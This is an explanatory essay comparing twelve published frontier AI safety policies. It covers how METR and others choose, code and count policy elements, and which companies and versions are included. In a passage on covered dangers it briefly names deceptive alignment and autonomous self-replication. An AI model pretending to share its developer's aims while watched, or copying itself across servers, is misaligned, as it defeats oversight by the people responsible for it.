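# Comparing frontier AI safety policies by their common elements: which documents are chosen, how they are coded, and what the results show

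## What is a frontier AI safety policy, and how are such policies compared?

A frontier AI safety policy is a document in which an AI developer explains how it will test its most capable models for severe dangers and what it will do if the tests find them. "Frontier" models are the most capable ones at a given time. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists the dangers that appear most often in these policies: help with making biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and AI that automates AI research at the level of a human expert. Developers give their policies different names, such as Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic), Preparedness Framework (OpenAI), and Frontier AI Risk Assessment (NVIDIA).

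Most of these policies center on a conditional promise. For example, if a model could give someone with only basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, OpenAI promises not to deploy it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. The condition is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the policy calls for stronger protections. The promised response usually has two parts. Deployment mitigations are safeguards on a model in use, such as training it to refuse certain requests, filtering its answers or monitoring its users. Model weight security protects against theft of the weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model, because a thief could run the model without the developer's filters. The policies also include governance rules on who decides that a model has crossed a threshold, who checks that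 decision, and what the company discloses.

The commitments differ in how specific they are. Meta writes that it will stop development if a model reaches its critical risk threshold and Meta cannot mitigate the risk. Amazon writes that its development team will apply "appropriate safeguards" once a model crosses a threshold, a phrase that by itself specifies very little. All of these commitments are statements of intent, and *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes the documents as covering tests and measures that developers "intend to implement". Comparing the policies therefore shows what companies have said they will do, but not whether they have done it.

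### From one policy to twelve

METR says it introduced the concept in 2023. Anthropic was the first company to try it, piloting a policy in September of that year, and several others followed voluntarily.

The idea became an industry-wide undertaking in May 2024, when sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit, an international meeting on AI safety in South Korea. Each company promised to publish a framework for evaluating and managing severe risks. Four more companies have joined since. Publication was slow at first, but Bengio and colleagues found that the number of companies with such a framework more than doubled in 2025.

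By December 2025, METR had counted twelve published policies. They come from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic (a small coding start-up), Naver (a Korean internet company), Meta, G42 (an Emirati technology group), Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA (a chipmaker). The other eight signatories had not published anything that METR counts.

METR proposed the idea of frontier AI safety policies and maintains a public index of them, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. On the same page, it offers to help developers who are considering a policy of their own, and states that listing a document does not mean endorsing its substance. These roles make METR a participant in the practice as well as an observer of it, but they do not make its comparison unreliable.

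### Legal duties to publish

In early 2026, most risk management in the industry was still voluntary, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), though a few jurisdictions had begun to turn parts of it into law. Since then, somewhat more of it has become law for the largest developers.

California moved first with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* (Public.Law) requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a developer is large if its annual gross revenue exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year, and penalties can reach $1 million per violation.

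The requirement to "comply with" a published policy gives a company a legal duty to keep promises it once made at its own discretion. This may make the documents more reliable, but it may also give the company's lawyers a reason to prefer discretionary language, such as "may" or "as appropriate", that leaves the company free not to act.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act contains the same duty in almost the same words (New York State Senate, *Transparency requirements*, 2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it will take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the client alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The final text follows California's more closely than the earlier one did. According to Morrison Foerster, it replaces a test based on computing power with California's revenue test, and cuts the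 maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reported that the state opened a registration portal on 10 November and that developers have until 1 January to register.

Illinois has also passed a law, SB 315, which takes effect in 2027. American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) treats the three states' laws together as the American regime for frontier models. Congress had enacted no comprehensive AI law by September 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). Still, all three state laws let developers meet certain state duties by complying with substantially equivalent federal standards.

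The European Union's AI Act places binding duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models, which it calls models "with systemic risk". The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the European Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance with those duties (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). The Code asks for a safety policy in its chapter on safety and security, where signatories commit to adopting a "state-of-the-art Safety and Security Framework" (text reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu). Companies that do not sign must still demonstrate compliance by other means (European Commission, *General FAQ*). The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing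 AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

The European Commission lists seven of the twelve developers whose policies METR compares as signatories of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the full Code, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta, NVIDIA, G42, Magic and Naver are not listed. The twelve developers therefore do not all face the same outside demands, which matters when explaining why two policies share a component.

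### A comparison as a grid

Twelve documents in twelve house styles are hard to hold in the mind at once. The usual remedy is a grid. The analyst lists the policies down one side and a set of components, or elements, along the other, then records in each cell whether that policy contains that element. This is a common-element comparison. METR uses nine elements, from capability thresholds to plans for updating the policy, so its twelve policies produce 108 cells. (METR prints the result as a list of developers under each element, which holds the same information.)

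The finished table depends on judgment as well as fact. Before filling it in, someone had to decide which documents to include, which version of each to use, which elements to look for, and what counts as a "yes".

METR notes that IBM has summarised its existing AI governance practices and that Samsung has published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices, but it counts neither document among the twelve frontier AI safety policies. An analyst with a looser definition of such a policy would include both, and the resulting table of fourteen would probably have more empty cells.

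Developers revise their safety policies, so a comparison covers only particular versions and can become outdated quickly. The December 2025 edition of METR's comparison uses version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, version 2 of OpenAI's and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's. Under the New York law, large developers will have to review their frameworks at least once a year and publish any material change within thirty days.

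The choice of elements can change the totals even when the policies stay the same. METR separates conditions for halting deployment (not releasing a model) from conditions for halting development (not continuing to build it), and finds the first in nine policies and the second in eight. Naver, Amazon and xAI appear only under deployment, and Magic and NVIDIA only under development. If METR had used a single element called "conditions for halting", every policy except Cohere's would have counted, and eleven of twelve would look like near-consensus. If it had required both kinds of condition, only six would have counted, which would look like an even split.

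METR defines accountability as "intentions to implement" internal and external oversight. All twelve policies meet this definition, which treats a company that plans oversight the same as one with a working oversight board. Fewer would presumably pass if the definition required a named body with the power to block a release.

### Coding a policy

In social science, coding means assigning passages of text to categories or scores according to written rules, called a codebook. The people who apply the rules are coders. Presence coding records only whether a policy contains an element. Graded coding scores how fully or how firmly the policy addresses it.

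Two invented developers, Alder and Birch, show the difference. On outside testing, Alder writes, "Before each release an outside laboratory will test the model, and we will publish its findings," while Birch writes, "We may consult outside experts as appropriate." Birch is more specific about model weight security. It writes, "We will keep model weights on isolated servers that only twenty named employees can enter," while Alder writes, "We may strengthen the protection of our model weights as needed."

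Suppose the codebook for presence coding tells the coder to record a yes wherever a policy mentions the measure. For graded coding, suppose it sets out a scale: 0 for no mention, 1 for a measure that the developer merely may take, 2 for a firm promise without detail, and 3 for a firm promise specific enough for an outsider to check. The results look like this:

| Developer | Outside testing, presence | Outside testing, graded | Weight security, presence | Weight security, graded |
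|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | Yes | 3 | Yes | 1 |
| Birch | Yes | 1 | Yes | 3 |

The two policies look identical under presence coding. Graded coding shows that each developer is firm where the other is vague, but adding up the grades hides this difference again, because Alder and Birch both total 4.

Presence coding could be stricter and count only sentences with "will" in them. Alder would then get a yes only for outside testing, and Birch only for weight security. How similar two policies look therefore depends on what the codebook counts as a yes, as well as on the type of coding.

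Graded coding, however, requires more judgement for every cell. If Birch had written "where feasible, we will consult outside experts", one coder might read it as a firm promise with a sensible exception and another might read it as optional, and the codebook above would not resolve the disagreement. Asking only whether a policy mentions an element is cruder, but it leaves two careful coders less to disagree about.

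### Who uses the comparisons

Regulators can use grids that compare safety policies. California and New York both ask developers to explain how they incorporate industry-consensus best practices, and the European Code calls for a "state-of-the-art" framework. To apply either phrase, an official needs to know what the rest of the industry does. A grid is a reasonable place to start, though a common practice isn't necessarily a good one. Grids also suit the broader purpose of the Californian law. In the text reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the legislature declares its intent to create more transparency, and published frameworks are of limited use to the public if it can't compare them.

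Researchers use comparisons to find gaps in the policies. In METR's table, for example, only seven of the twelve policies commit to full capability elicitation, which means testing a model in a way that does not underestimate its abilities. Every capability threshold depends on a test result, so the five policies without this commitment are worth rereading. METR describes a similar purpose for its index, which it hopes will enable "more dialogue, comparison, and critique".

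Finally, developers can use these comparisons to draft their own policies. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a model policy for a hypothetical company, with sample language and blanks to fill in. METR drew it mainly from the European Code and secondarily from *Common Elements*, and released it into the public domain. In November 2025, METR (2025) followed with a version that marks which passages derive from the Code, which from SB 53, and which from neither, with best practices included in the last group. A company that builds its policy on such a template will be marked as having many of the same elements in the next comparison.

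## Which comparisons exist, and where did their lists of elements come from?

METR published the first edition of *Common Elements* in August 2024, three months after the Seoul summit. Sixteen companies had promised a safety policy by then, but only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had a detailed one. METR identified the elements those three policies shared and printed excerpts from the policies under each element. This in effect gave the other thirteen companies a guide to what a policy could look like. The report had no table of which policy included which element, and didn't need one, since all three policies included every element listed.

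That list had eight items. The first was "covered threat models", where a threat model is an account of how an AI system could contribute to severe harm. The conditions for halting development and deployment were a single item. METR presented the list as an elaboration of the Seoul commitments, and most of the items have a counterpart there. Full capability elicitation has no counterpart in the four commitments that METR quotes, so it seems to have come from the policies themselves.

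The November 2024 edition kept the eight headings and the three companies, and mostly updated the contents. METR replaced its excerpts from Anthropic's old policy with ones from the October 2024 version. It also dropped a statement that language models gave would-be makers of biological weapons little more help than a search engine, and instead reported OpenAI's finding that two of its new models could help experts plan how to produce known biological threats.

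By March 2025 there were twelve policies, and the document's purpose had changed to checking whether the nine additional policies had the components METR had already identified. METR included its first table of which policies contain which element. One of its two changes to the list was to split halting into separate elements for deployment and development. One heading had been enough for the original three policies, which all contained both. METR probably split the element because it found that Naver and Amazon had conditions only for halting deployment, and Magic only for halting development.

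The other change renamed "covered threat models" to "capability thresholds" but kept the definition, which had always been about thresholds. The name matters to the count because all twelve policies identify some dangers that they cover, whereas METR found capability thresholds in only nine.

The December 2025 edition has the same twelve developers and the same nine elements, and METR added guidance from the European Code of Practice and California's SB 53. METR's website still showed this edition in June 2026. The nine elements, as METR defines them, are:

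1. Capability thresholds: levels of ability that call for new mitigations.
2. Model weight security: measures against unauthorised access to the weights.
3. Deployment mitigations: limits on access, and safeguards in the model itself.
4. Conditions for halting deployment: a commitment to stop deploying models if dangerous abilities emerge before the right mitigations are ready.
5. Conditions for halting development: the same commitment applied to building the model.
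6. Full capability elicitation: an intention not to underestimate models in tests.
7. Timing and frequency of evaluations: concrete timelines for when and how often the developer must test, for example before deployment and during training.
8. Accountability: an intention to set up internal and external oversight.
9. Updating the policy: an intention to revise the policy periodically, with a procedure for doing so.

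Under these definitions, a policy counts as covering either kind of halting only if it makes a commitment, but an intention is enough for elicitation, accountability and updating.

### Measured against the first three policies

METR originally used "common" to mean shared by the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, then looked for the same elements in other companies' policies. In the March 2025 table, the original three appear under every element, which was almost inevitable because the elements came from their policies. The other nine companies fill 57 of their 81 cells. That figure measures how closely the nine resemble the original three, but the table doesn't measure what the nine share with one another.

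If all nine newcomers had promised to carry insurance against damage from their models, and none of the original three had, the promise would appear in nine of the twelve policies, as many as contained capability thresholds in March 2025. METR's table would still have no row for it. Full capability elicitation has a row, with seven of the twelve policies, because the original three all included it.

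There are two smaller omissions, each a trait that two newcomers share but that has no row. METR notes, in a paragraph about how the policies differ, that xAI and Magic rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks, unlike most of the others, and that NVIDIA and Cohere emphasise domain-specific risks rather than catastrophes alone.

METR was more flexible about its list of dangers than about its list of elements, though it could have revised both in the same way. In August 2024 it named four dangerous abilities that the three developers test for, including autonomous replication, in which a model copies itself across servers and earns the money to keep running. By March 2025 METR had moved autonomous replication to a list of abilities that only some policies cover, alongside advanced persuasion and deceptive alignment (in which a model pretends to share its developer's aims while it is being watched).

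There is still a good argument for leaving the list alone, because METR drew up nearly all of it without using the nine later policies and so can't have picked those elements to make the later policies look alike. It is also useful to know whether the practice of the first three companies has spread to the rest of the industry, which is what METR said it was investigating. But the results are not a complete list of what the twelve policies have in common.

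Such an inventory requires a different procedure, like the one Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025) used in *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*. They reviewed 13 documents that propose ways to reduce AI risks, most of them from governments, standards bodies and research organisations. They first grouped the measures in four documents into a provisional list. Then they looked for measures that didn't fit, revised the list to include them, and tried the new version on another document. After three rounds they had 23 subcategories, which covered 815 of the 831 measures they had extracted, and they reported the other 16. If METR had applied this procedure to the nine later policies, any element that several of them shared but the original three lacked would have shown up among the measures that didn't fit.

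### The other lists

The UK government listed what a safety policy should cover before METR did. Its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, published in October 2023, about a month after Anthropic's policy, described nine processes and accompanied the government's request for companies to publish their policies. The number of processes reflects how finely the government chose to divide the subject, and Saeri and colleagues extracted 170 separate measures from the same document.

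Later lists divide it into fewer parts. *Emerging Practices in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson, 2025), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, lists three core areas: risk identification and assessment, risk mitigation, and governance. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) has four components because it separates identification from assessment. The Frontier Model Forum's *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a 2024 brief from an industry body of frontier developers, has five because it gives thresholds their own heading. A longer list does not necessarily cover more, since four of METR's nine elements (weight security, deployment mitigations and both kinds of halting) fit inside the Forum's single component of risk mitigation.

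These lists also serve different purposes. Buhl and colleagues summarise current thinking among companies, governments and researchers on how to write an effective policy, so they can include practices that no company has adopted yet. The Forum describes its components as a preliminary consensus among its member firms about how to structure a policy. It drew them from the Seoul commitments, its members' own policies and expert input, and footnotes in its brief match most of them to numbered commitments. Much of the brief is advice to firms, for example to explain why they chose their thresholds and to say how outsiders helped to develop the policy.

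The Forum's brief also shows the risk of generalising from a handful of policies. It describes a commitment to restrict development and deployment when safeguards fall short as "present in all existing safety frameworks", but only a few firms had published a framework by then. In March 2025 METR found no conditions for halting either development or deployment in the policies of Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA.

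The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, describes the same twelve developers' policies in a table, without using a checklist. One column gives the risks each policy covers, and the other gives its "risk tiers or equivalent" and the safeguards attached to each tier. Because the entries are descriptions, the table can include policies that don't meet METR's definitions. NVIDIA and Cohere, which METR did not credit with capability thresholds in March 2025, both have entries under risk tiers. NVIDIA gives models a risk score from 1 to 5, and a higher score mainly brings more review, up to approval by an independent committee. Cohere grades the likelihood and severity of harm in context. Readers can see from the table that these scores and grades differ greatly from each other and from Amazon's thresholds, but they can't use it to count how many policies share an element.

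In the text around its table, METR describes further differences that have no row. Some policies include a safety margin between the test result that prompts action and the threshold itself. Policies also differ in how far their mitigation commitments go, for example whether they include deleting a model's weights or only pausing work on it.

METR also links to two narrower reviews. A Carnegie paper summarises capability thresholds, mitigations and evaluations, and a Federation of American Scientists article criticises the policies for underspecified thresholds and mitigations that are not cautious enough.

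In *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and partner organisations, Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025) took their headings from international risk-management standards rather than from the policies themselves. They relied chiefly on ISO 31000, which applies to organisations of any kind, and ISO/IEC 23894, which adapts it to AI. They then compared the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with these standards. They chose these five policies as the most established, and say the choice implies no judgement of quality.

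| Who made the list | Number of elements | Where the elements come from | What only this list includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | 9 (8 in the 2024 editions) | Existing policies: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Full capability elicitation as an element in its own right; separate elements for halting deployment and halting development |
| Buhl and colleagues | 3 core areas | Current thinking among companies, governments and researchers | Government and academic advice alongside company practice |
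| Frontier Model Forum | 5 components | The Seoul commitments, members' policies and expert input | An account of how outsiders helped to develop the policy |
| Bengio and colleagues | 2 columns | Existing policies: all twelve | Each company's own risk tiers, with the response attached to each |
| Ziosi and colleagues | 6 headings | Outside standards, chiefly ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 | The limits of what the developer knows about each risk |

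These lists are not independent. The Forum refers its readers to METR's *Common Elements* for examples of its components. Ziosi and colleagues cite Buhl and colleagues, the Forum and METR when they describe what the policies share. The second key update to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) has a short list of common elements, including evaluations that draw out a model's full capabilities, and the list looks much like METR's. Even the Seoul commitments came after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published their policies. So although capability thresholds appear on one list after another, this is weaker evidence of agreement than it would be if each list had been made independently.

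### Lists drawn from the documents and lists drawn from a standard

An analyst working "bottom up", as Saeri and colleagues call it, reads the policies first and groups their contents into a list of elements. Every element in such a list appears in at least one policy, so the list can show that a particular company lacks something but never that every company does. An analyst working "top down" takes the list from another source, then reads the policies, and may find that no policy contains a particular element. METR's list is bottom up for the original three policies and top down for the nine that followed.

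Under ISO 31000, an organisation that identifies a risk should also consider the limits of its knowledge and the reliability of its information. Ziosi and colleagues found that the policies tend to omit both, even though the dangers they cover are highly uncertain. For example, a threshold for biological weapons depends on a judgement about which steps an attacker would find hardest. If the developer does not say how good its evidence for that judgement is, an outsider can't tell how much of a safety margin the threshold needs. Someone who only compared the five policies with each other could miss this gap, because there is no passage about it to code.

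Some omissions can be found without a standard. Ziosi and colleagues also report that most of the policies are vague or silent about whether the company will give risk management enough staff and money. ISO standards cover this, but companies also promised to assign "sufficient resources" in the sixth Seoul commitment (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024)), so a comparison based on their own promises would have found the omission. Likewise, the policies rarely include a justification for their choice of thresholds, which the Frontier Model Forum had already told its members to provide.

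In the standards, the level of a risk depends on how probable the harm is and how bad it would be. The aviation standard, for example, is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Ziosi and colleagues found that the five AI policies they studied tie their thresholds to capabilities, often with no explicit link to likelihood or consequences. It is therefore unclear whether the same tier means the same level of risk for biological weapons as for automated AI research. Cohere's policy, which is not one of the five, does grade harm by likelihood and severity, as the table by Bengio and colleagues shows. A list drawn from all twelve documents could therefore have included this element, but the reason to think that the other companies should have it too comes from the standards.

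A company may follow practices that its published policy doesn't mention. Ziosi and colleagues acknowledge that developers may weigh uncertainties internally without publishing anything about them. This limits any comparison of published documents, but it matters more for top-down comparisons, which find more elements missing. For instance, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which takes its 65 criteria from other high-risk industries, gives most developers a score near zero for identifying previously unknown risks.

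Standards also have gaps. Standards bodies work by consensus and revise each text only every few years, and they wrote the AI standards for an earlier generation of systems. Ziosi and colleagues found that risk-management standards rarely feature the third-party stress tests that OpenAI's policy mentions. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which covers safety in general, has no equivalent of the quick initial checks that Microsoft uses to decide whether a model needs a deeper assessment. An analyst who scored the policies against these standards alone would give OpenAI and Microsoft little or no credit for these practices.

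## Whose documents are compared, and whose are left out?

METR includes a company in its comparison if the company has published a frontier AI safety policy. Applying this rule takes judgement, and the rule affects how much agreement METR finds among the policies.

METR's comparison leaves out eight of the twenty Seoul signatories. METR lists six of the eight as not having published a policy by December 2025: 01.AI, Minimax and Zhipu AI (China), Mistral AI (France), Inflection AI (United States) and the Technology Innovation Institute (Abu Dhabi). These six include every Chinese signatory and the only one based in the European Union, so none of the twelve policies METR compares comes from China or the European Union.

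The other two, IBM and Samsung, are harder to classify. METR doesn't count their documents, but in a footnote to its comparison it calls them "similar" to the twelve and says the companies published them in response to Seoul. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites IBM's document as *Trustworthy AI at Scale: IBM's AI Safety and Governance Framework*. IBM and Samsung could reasonably believe they have kept their promise, but METR's decision to go by subject matter rather than title is defensible.

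In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the same twelve companies' frameworks for SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management. They describe the twelve as the companies that fulfilled their Seoul commitments and name the six that did not. IBM and Samsung are in neither group.

Stelling and colleagues also note that Alibaba and DeepSeek never signed. Not signing is common among Chinese developers. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed nine leading Chinese developers. Of those nine, only Minimax and Zhipu AI are among the twenty signatories.

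### Who has published since

DeepSeek published a policy on 3 December 2026. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026). In each area DeepSeek will sort its unreleased models into three tiers by comparing them with other companies' models:

- L1 models are weaker than the strongest open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download. DeepSeek may release their weights after an ordinary safety assessment.
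- L2 models match or beat the strongest open-weight model but fall short of the frontier. They need further risk analysis, mitigations and the approval of an ethics committee.
- L3 models have reached the frontier. DeepSeek may release their weights only if an assessment shows a sufficient safety margin below its red lines, and the committee must approve this too.

DeepSeek assesses downloadable weights separately from its website and programming interface. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) explains that when the company tests a model it might release openly, it leaves out the safeguards that run on its own servers, because people who download the weights can run the model without them.

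By METR's definitions, this policy seems to contain deployment mitigations, a condition for halting deployment and some internal oversight. It is less clear whether the tiers count as capability thresholds, because they change depending on what competitors have released. The document is a 12-page summary, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), so DeepSeek's internal rules may contain elements that it leaves out.

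ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek took its red-line categories partly from a framework by Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI. The laboratory applies that framework in its own risk assessments, such as *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026). Neither the laboratory nor Concordia AI signed the Seoul commitments, so a comparison that starts from the signatories would leave out both.

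At least two of the six signatories without a policy, Mistral and Z.ai, had still not published one by mid-2026. The Future of Life Institute, which graded nine companies on evidence up to 3 June for its *AI Safety Index* (2026), urged both to do so. (Z.ai is the new name of Zhipu AI, according to CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre.) The evidence for the other four is METR's list from December 2025.

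Mistral and Z.ai are both active developers. In October 2026 Mistral launched its largest model yet, with a trillion parameters. Z.ai held back the weights of its GLM-5.3 model for two weeks while security partners evaluated it, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The delay was a real precaution, but a comparison of published policies would not include it.

So far, the new laws have had more effect on companies that already had a policy. California's duty to publish applies to developers that meet the revenue test and have trained, or are training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations (Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations* gives the compute figure). The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached. All five were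 already among METR's twelve companies.

By contrast, a company can comply with the European Code without publishing its whole policy. Signatories must give the AI Office unredacted access to their framework, but they need to publish only a summary, and only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Mistral and IBM have signed, according to the Wikipedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Mistral may therefore have a detailed policy that is available to regulators but not to METR.

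### Nine of twelve, or nine of twenty

METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve policies (75%), which it describes in its conclusion as "nearly every policy". But the same nine companies make up 45% of the Seoul signatories. The table shows the share of companies with capability thresholds in four comparison sets, using METR's December 2025 entries throughout.

| Comparison set | Developers | With capability thresholds | Share |
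|---|---|---|---|
| METR's twelve | 12 | 9 | 75% |
| The twelve plus IBM and Samsung, if neither document has thresholds | 14 | 9 | 64% |
| The Future of Life Institute's nine | 9 | 5 | 56% |
| All Seoul signatories, counting only METR's twelve policies | 20 | 9 | 45% |

The percentages for the other elements also fall when all twenty signatories are counted. Deployment mitigations, accountability and updating drop from 100% of policies to 60% of signatories. Across all nine elements, METR's twelve policies fill 89 of 108 cells, or 82%. The same 89 entries would fill 49% of a table with twenty rows.

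The right denominator is twelve for claims about what published policies contain, but twenty is better for assessing whether the companies that made promises at Seoul have kept them. Using twenty would require a closer look at IBM's and Samsung's documents, because the figure would be 55% if both contained thresholds.

Neither number represents the whole industry, because signing was voluntary and most of the leading Chinese developers didn't sign. Counting companies also gives Magic the same weight as OpenAI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have policies with thresholds, so the share of frontier AI use covered by such policies is probably well above 45%.

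### Why published policies tend to look alike

Suppose a city wants to know how restaurants handle food allergies, and an inspector reads only the allergy policies posted on restaurant doors. Most would probably mention training staff and labelling dishes. The inspector would learn what posted policies usually contain, but little about how restaurants in general handle allergies, because those that haven't considered allergies wouldn't have posted a policy.

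METR's rule has a similar effect. A developer that sees no point in capability thresholds can decline to publish a policy, and the comparison then omits it instead of showing a row of blanks. Mistral may be such a case. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers write that its leadership consistently downplays frontier risk and at times dismisses it. If that is right, METR's table does not show one of the sharpest disagreements among the signatories.

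Cohere does put its disagreement in writing. Stelling and colleagues report that its policy rejects radiological and nuclear risks, as well as self-replicating AI, on the grounds that research into how likely these harms are is still immature. Readers can dispute that reasoning because Cohere has stated it.

The companies that publish also had similar instructions. A company that set out to satisfy the Seoul commitments would include many of METR's elements even if it had never read another company's policy. California's law will strengthen this effect because it prescribes what the largest developers must write about, including thresholds, third-party assessment and internal governance. It also reduces self-selection, since those developers must now publish.

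DeepSeek never signed the Seoul commitments, yet its policy resembles the others in several ways. This suggests that the similarity isn't only a result of comparing companies that signed. But DeepSeek is only one case, and it also had earlier work to draw on.

### Choosing among a developer's documents

METR's twelve documents differ in purpose. Cohere's is a security framework for business customers that covers harms including malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outcomes and insecure code. NVIDIA's "risk assessment" covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and unlawful discrimination at scale, and its risk categories depend partly on what a model is for. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, only a minority of policies cover discrimination or child sexual exploitation.

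These harms are serious, but they are not the catastrophes that most of the other policies address. METR still counts both documents. It leaves out IBM's because it is not about severe risks, although Cohere's is hard to distinguish from IBM's on this point.

METR's borderline decision to include Cohere and NVIDIA makes the policies look less alike. Cohere has four of METR's nine elements and NVIDIA has five. Without them, thresholds would appear in nine of ten policies rather than nine of twelve. Leaving out IBM and Samsung, also a borderline decision, probably made the policies look more alike.

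Some developers have more than one document that could be compared. In December 2025, a month before California's law took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. Stelling and colleagues scored the Responsible Scaling Policy because it is more comprehensive, and METR's December edition also uses it. That choice is sensible for finding out how much Anthropic has said, but less obviously right for finding out what it must do. If the compliance document is the one that California can enforce, the Responsible Scaling Policy may contain fuller promises with less legal force. METR acknowledges in its disclaimer that a gap between a policy and a legal requirement may mean only that the company keeps separate compliance documents.

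Model cards are the reports that developers release with a model to describe its abilities and test results. SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, used these and any other public document. Stelling and colleagues dropped them for three reasons. A policy commits a company to keep doing something, whereas a model card may record what a company did once. Larger companies publish more, so counting everything would favour them. And model cards vary so much in depth, even within one company, that they are hard to score consistently.

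The first reason seems to me the strongest, and their example is good. Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming (attacking a model to look for unexpected dangers) in 2022. If its current policy doesn't mention the practice, a coder can't tell whether Anthropic still does it.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out model cards is a limitation, because a company with a thin policy may still follow good practices, and one with a detailed policy may break its commitments. In a comparison of policies alone, for example, xAI gets credit for committing to share evaluation results, even though it released Grok 4 without a model card.

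The choice of documents can also change how companies rank. Stelling and colleagues place Meta just above Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch, a ratings site that also considers research and model cards, places Google DeepMind far above Meta. The two ratings also use different criteria, so the choice of documents probably explains only part of the difference.

### A narrow set or a wide one

The case for a narrow set is that its documents are comparable. Each is a forward-looking statement about severe risks, so a coder can apply the same question to all of them, and a reader can check the answers against the text. Coders also have time to examine each policy in more detail. Stelling and colleagues apply 65 criteria to the policies alone, whereas the Future of Life Institute has 37 indicators for everything a company does about safety, and only four of them concern its policy.

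Comparing a wide set of companies is useful because people usually want to know about the whole industry. The Future of Life Institute chose the nine companies in its index mainly for the capability of their models and their continued investment, and included at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia. Not publishing a safety policy doesn't keep a company out of the index. The institute also draws on model cards, research papers, benchmark results and a survey, so it can give credit for practices that no policy mentions.

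Companies that stay silent are still a problem for the institute because they give it less to grade. Only five of the nine companies answered the survey. Public test results are also scarce, at least in China. China Economic Review reports that SemiAnalysis found results for a specific model in only 31 of 857 releases. The companies may have run tests without publishing the results.

Companies without a published policy are also awkward to grade. In the index's section on safety frameworks, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a D-minus without having published a framework, while xAI, which had published one, received a D. The institute says the two Chinese companies' grades largely reflect Chinese regulation. The institute has a point, since China relies less than the United States on companies publishing their own rules, and a developer without a policy may still have legal duties. But the grade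 then measures something different for Z.ai than for xAI.

A comparison could avoid much of this by coding only the comparable documents but still listing the other developers, marked "no published policy" rather than "no". METR already names the missing signatories on its index page. Adding them to the table of elements would take eight more rows and a note on the documents from IBM and Samsung. Readers would then be less likely to mistake nine of twelve policies for three-quarters of the industry.

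## Which version of each policy is compared?

METR published the latest edition of *Common Elements* on 9 December 2025. Three weeks later xAI replaced its policy, and by September 2026 five more of the twelve developers had replaced theirs. As a result, 47 of the 89 "yes" entries in METR's table are based on superseded versions.

METR gives version numbers only for the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The other dates below come from *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), which collects every public version of the twelve policies that Zhu could retrieve. The last column shows where each policy stood in September 2026.

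| Developer | Version in METR's December 2025 edition | Newer version by September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.2 (May 2025) | 3.4 (July 2026) |
| OpenAI | 2 (April 2025) | None |
| Google DeepMind | 3.0 (September 2025) | 3.1 (April 2026) |
| Magic | 1.0 (July 2024) | None |
| Naver | Unnumbered (June 2024) | 2.0 (July 2026) |
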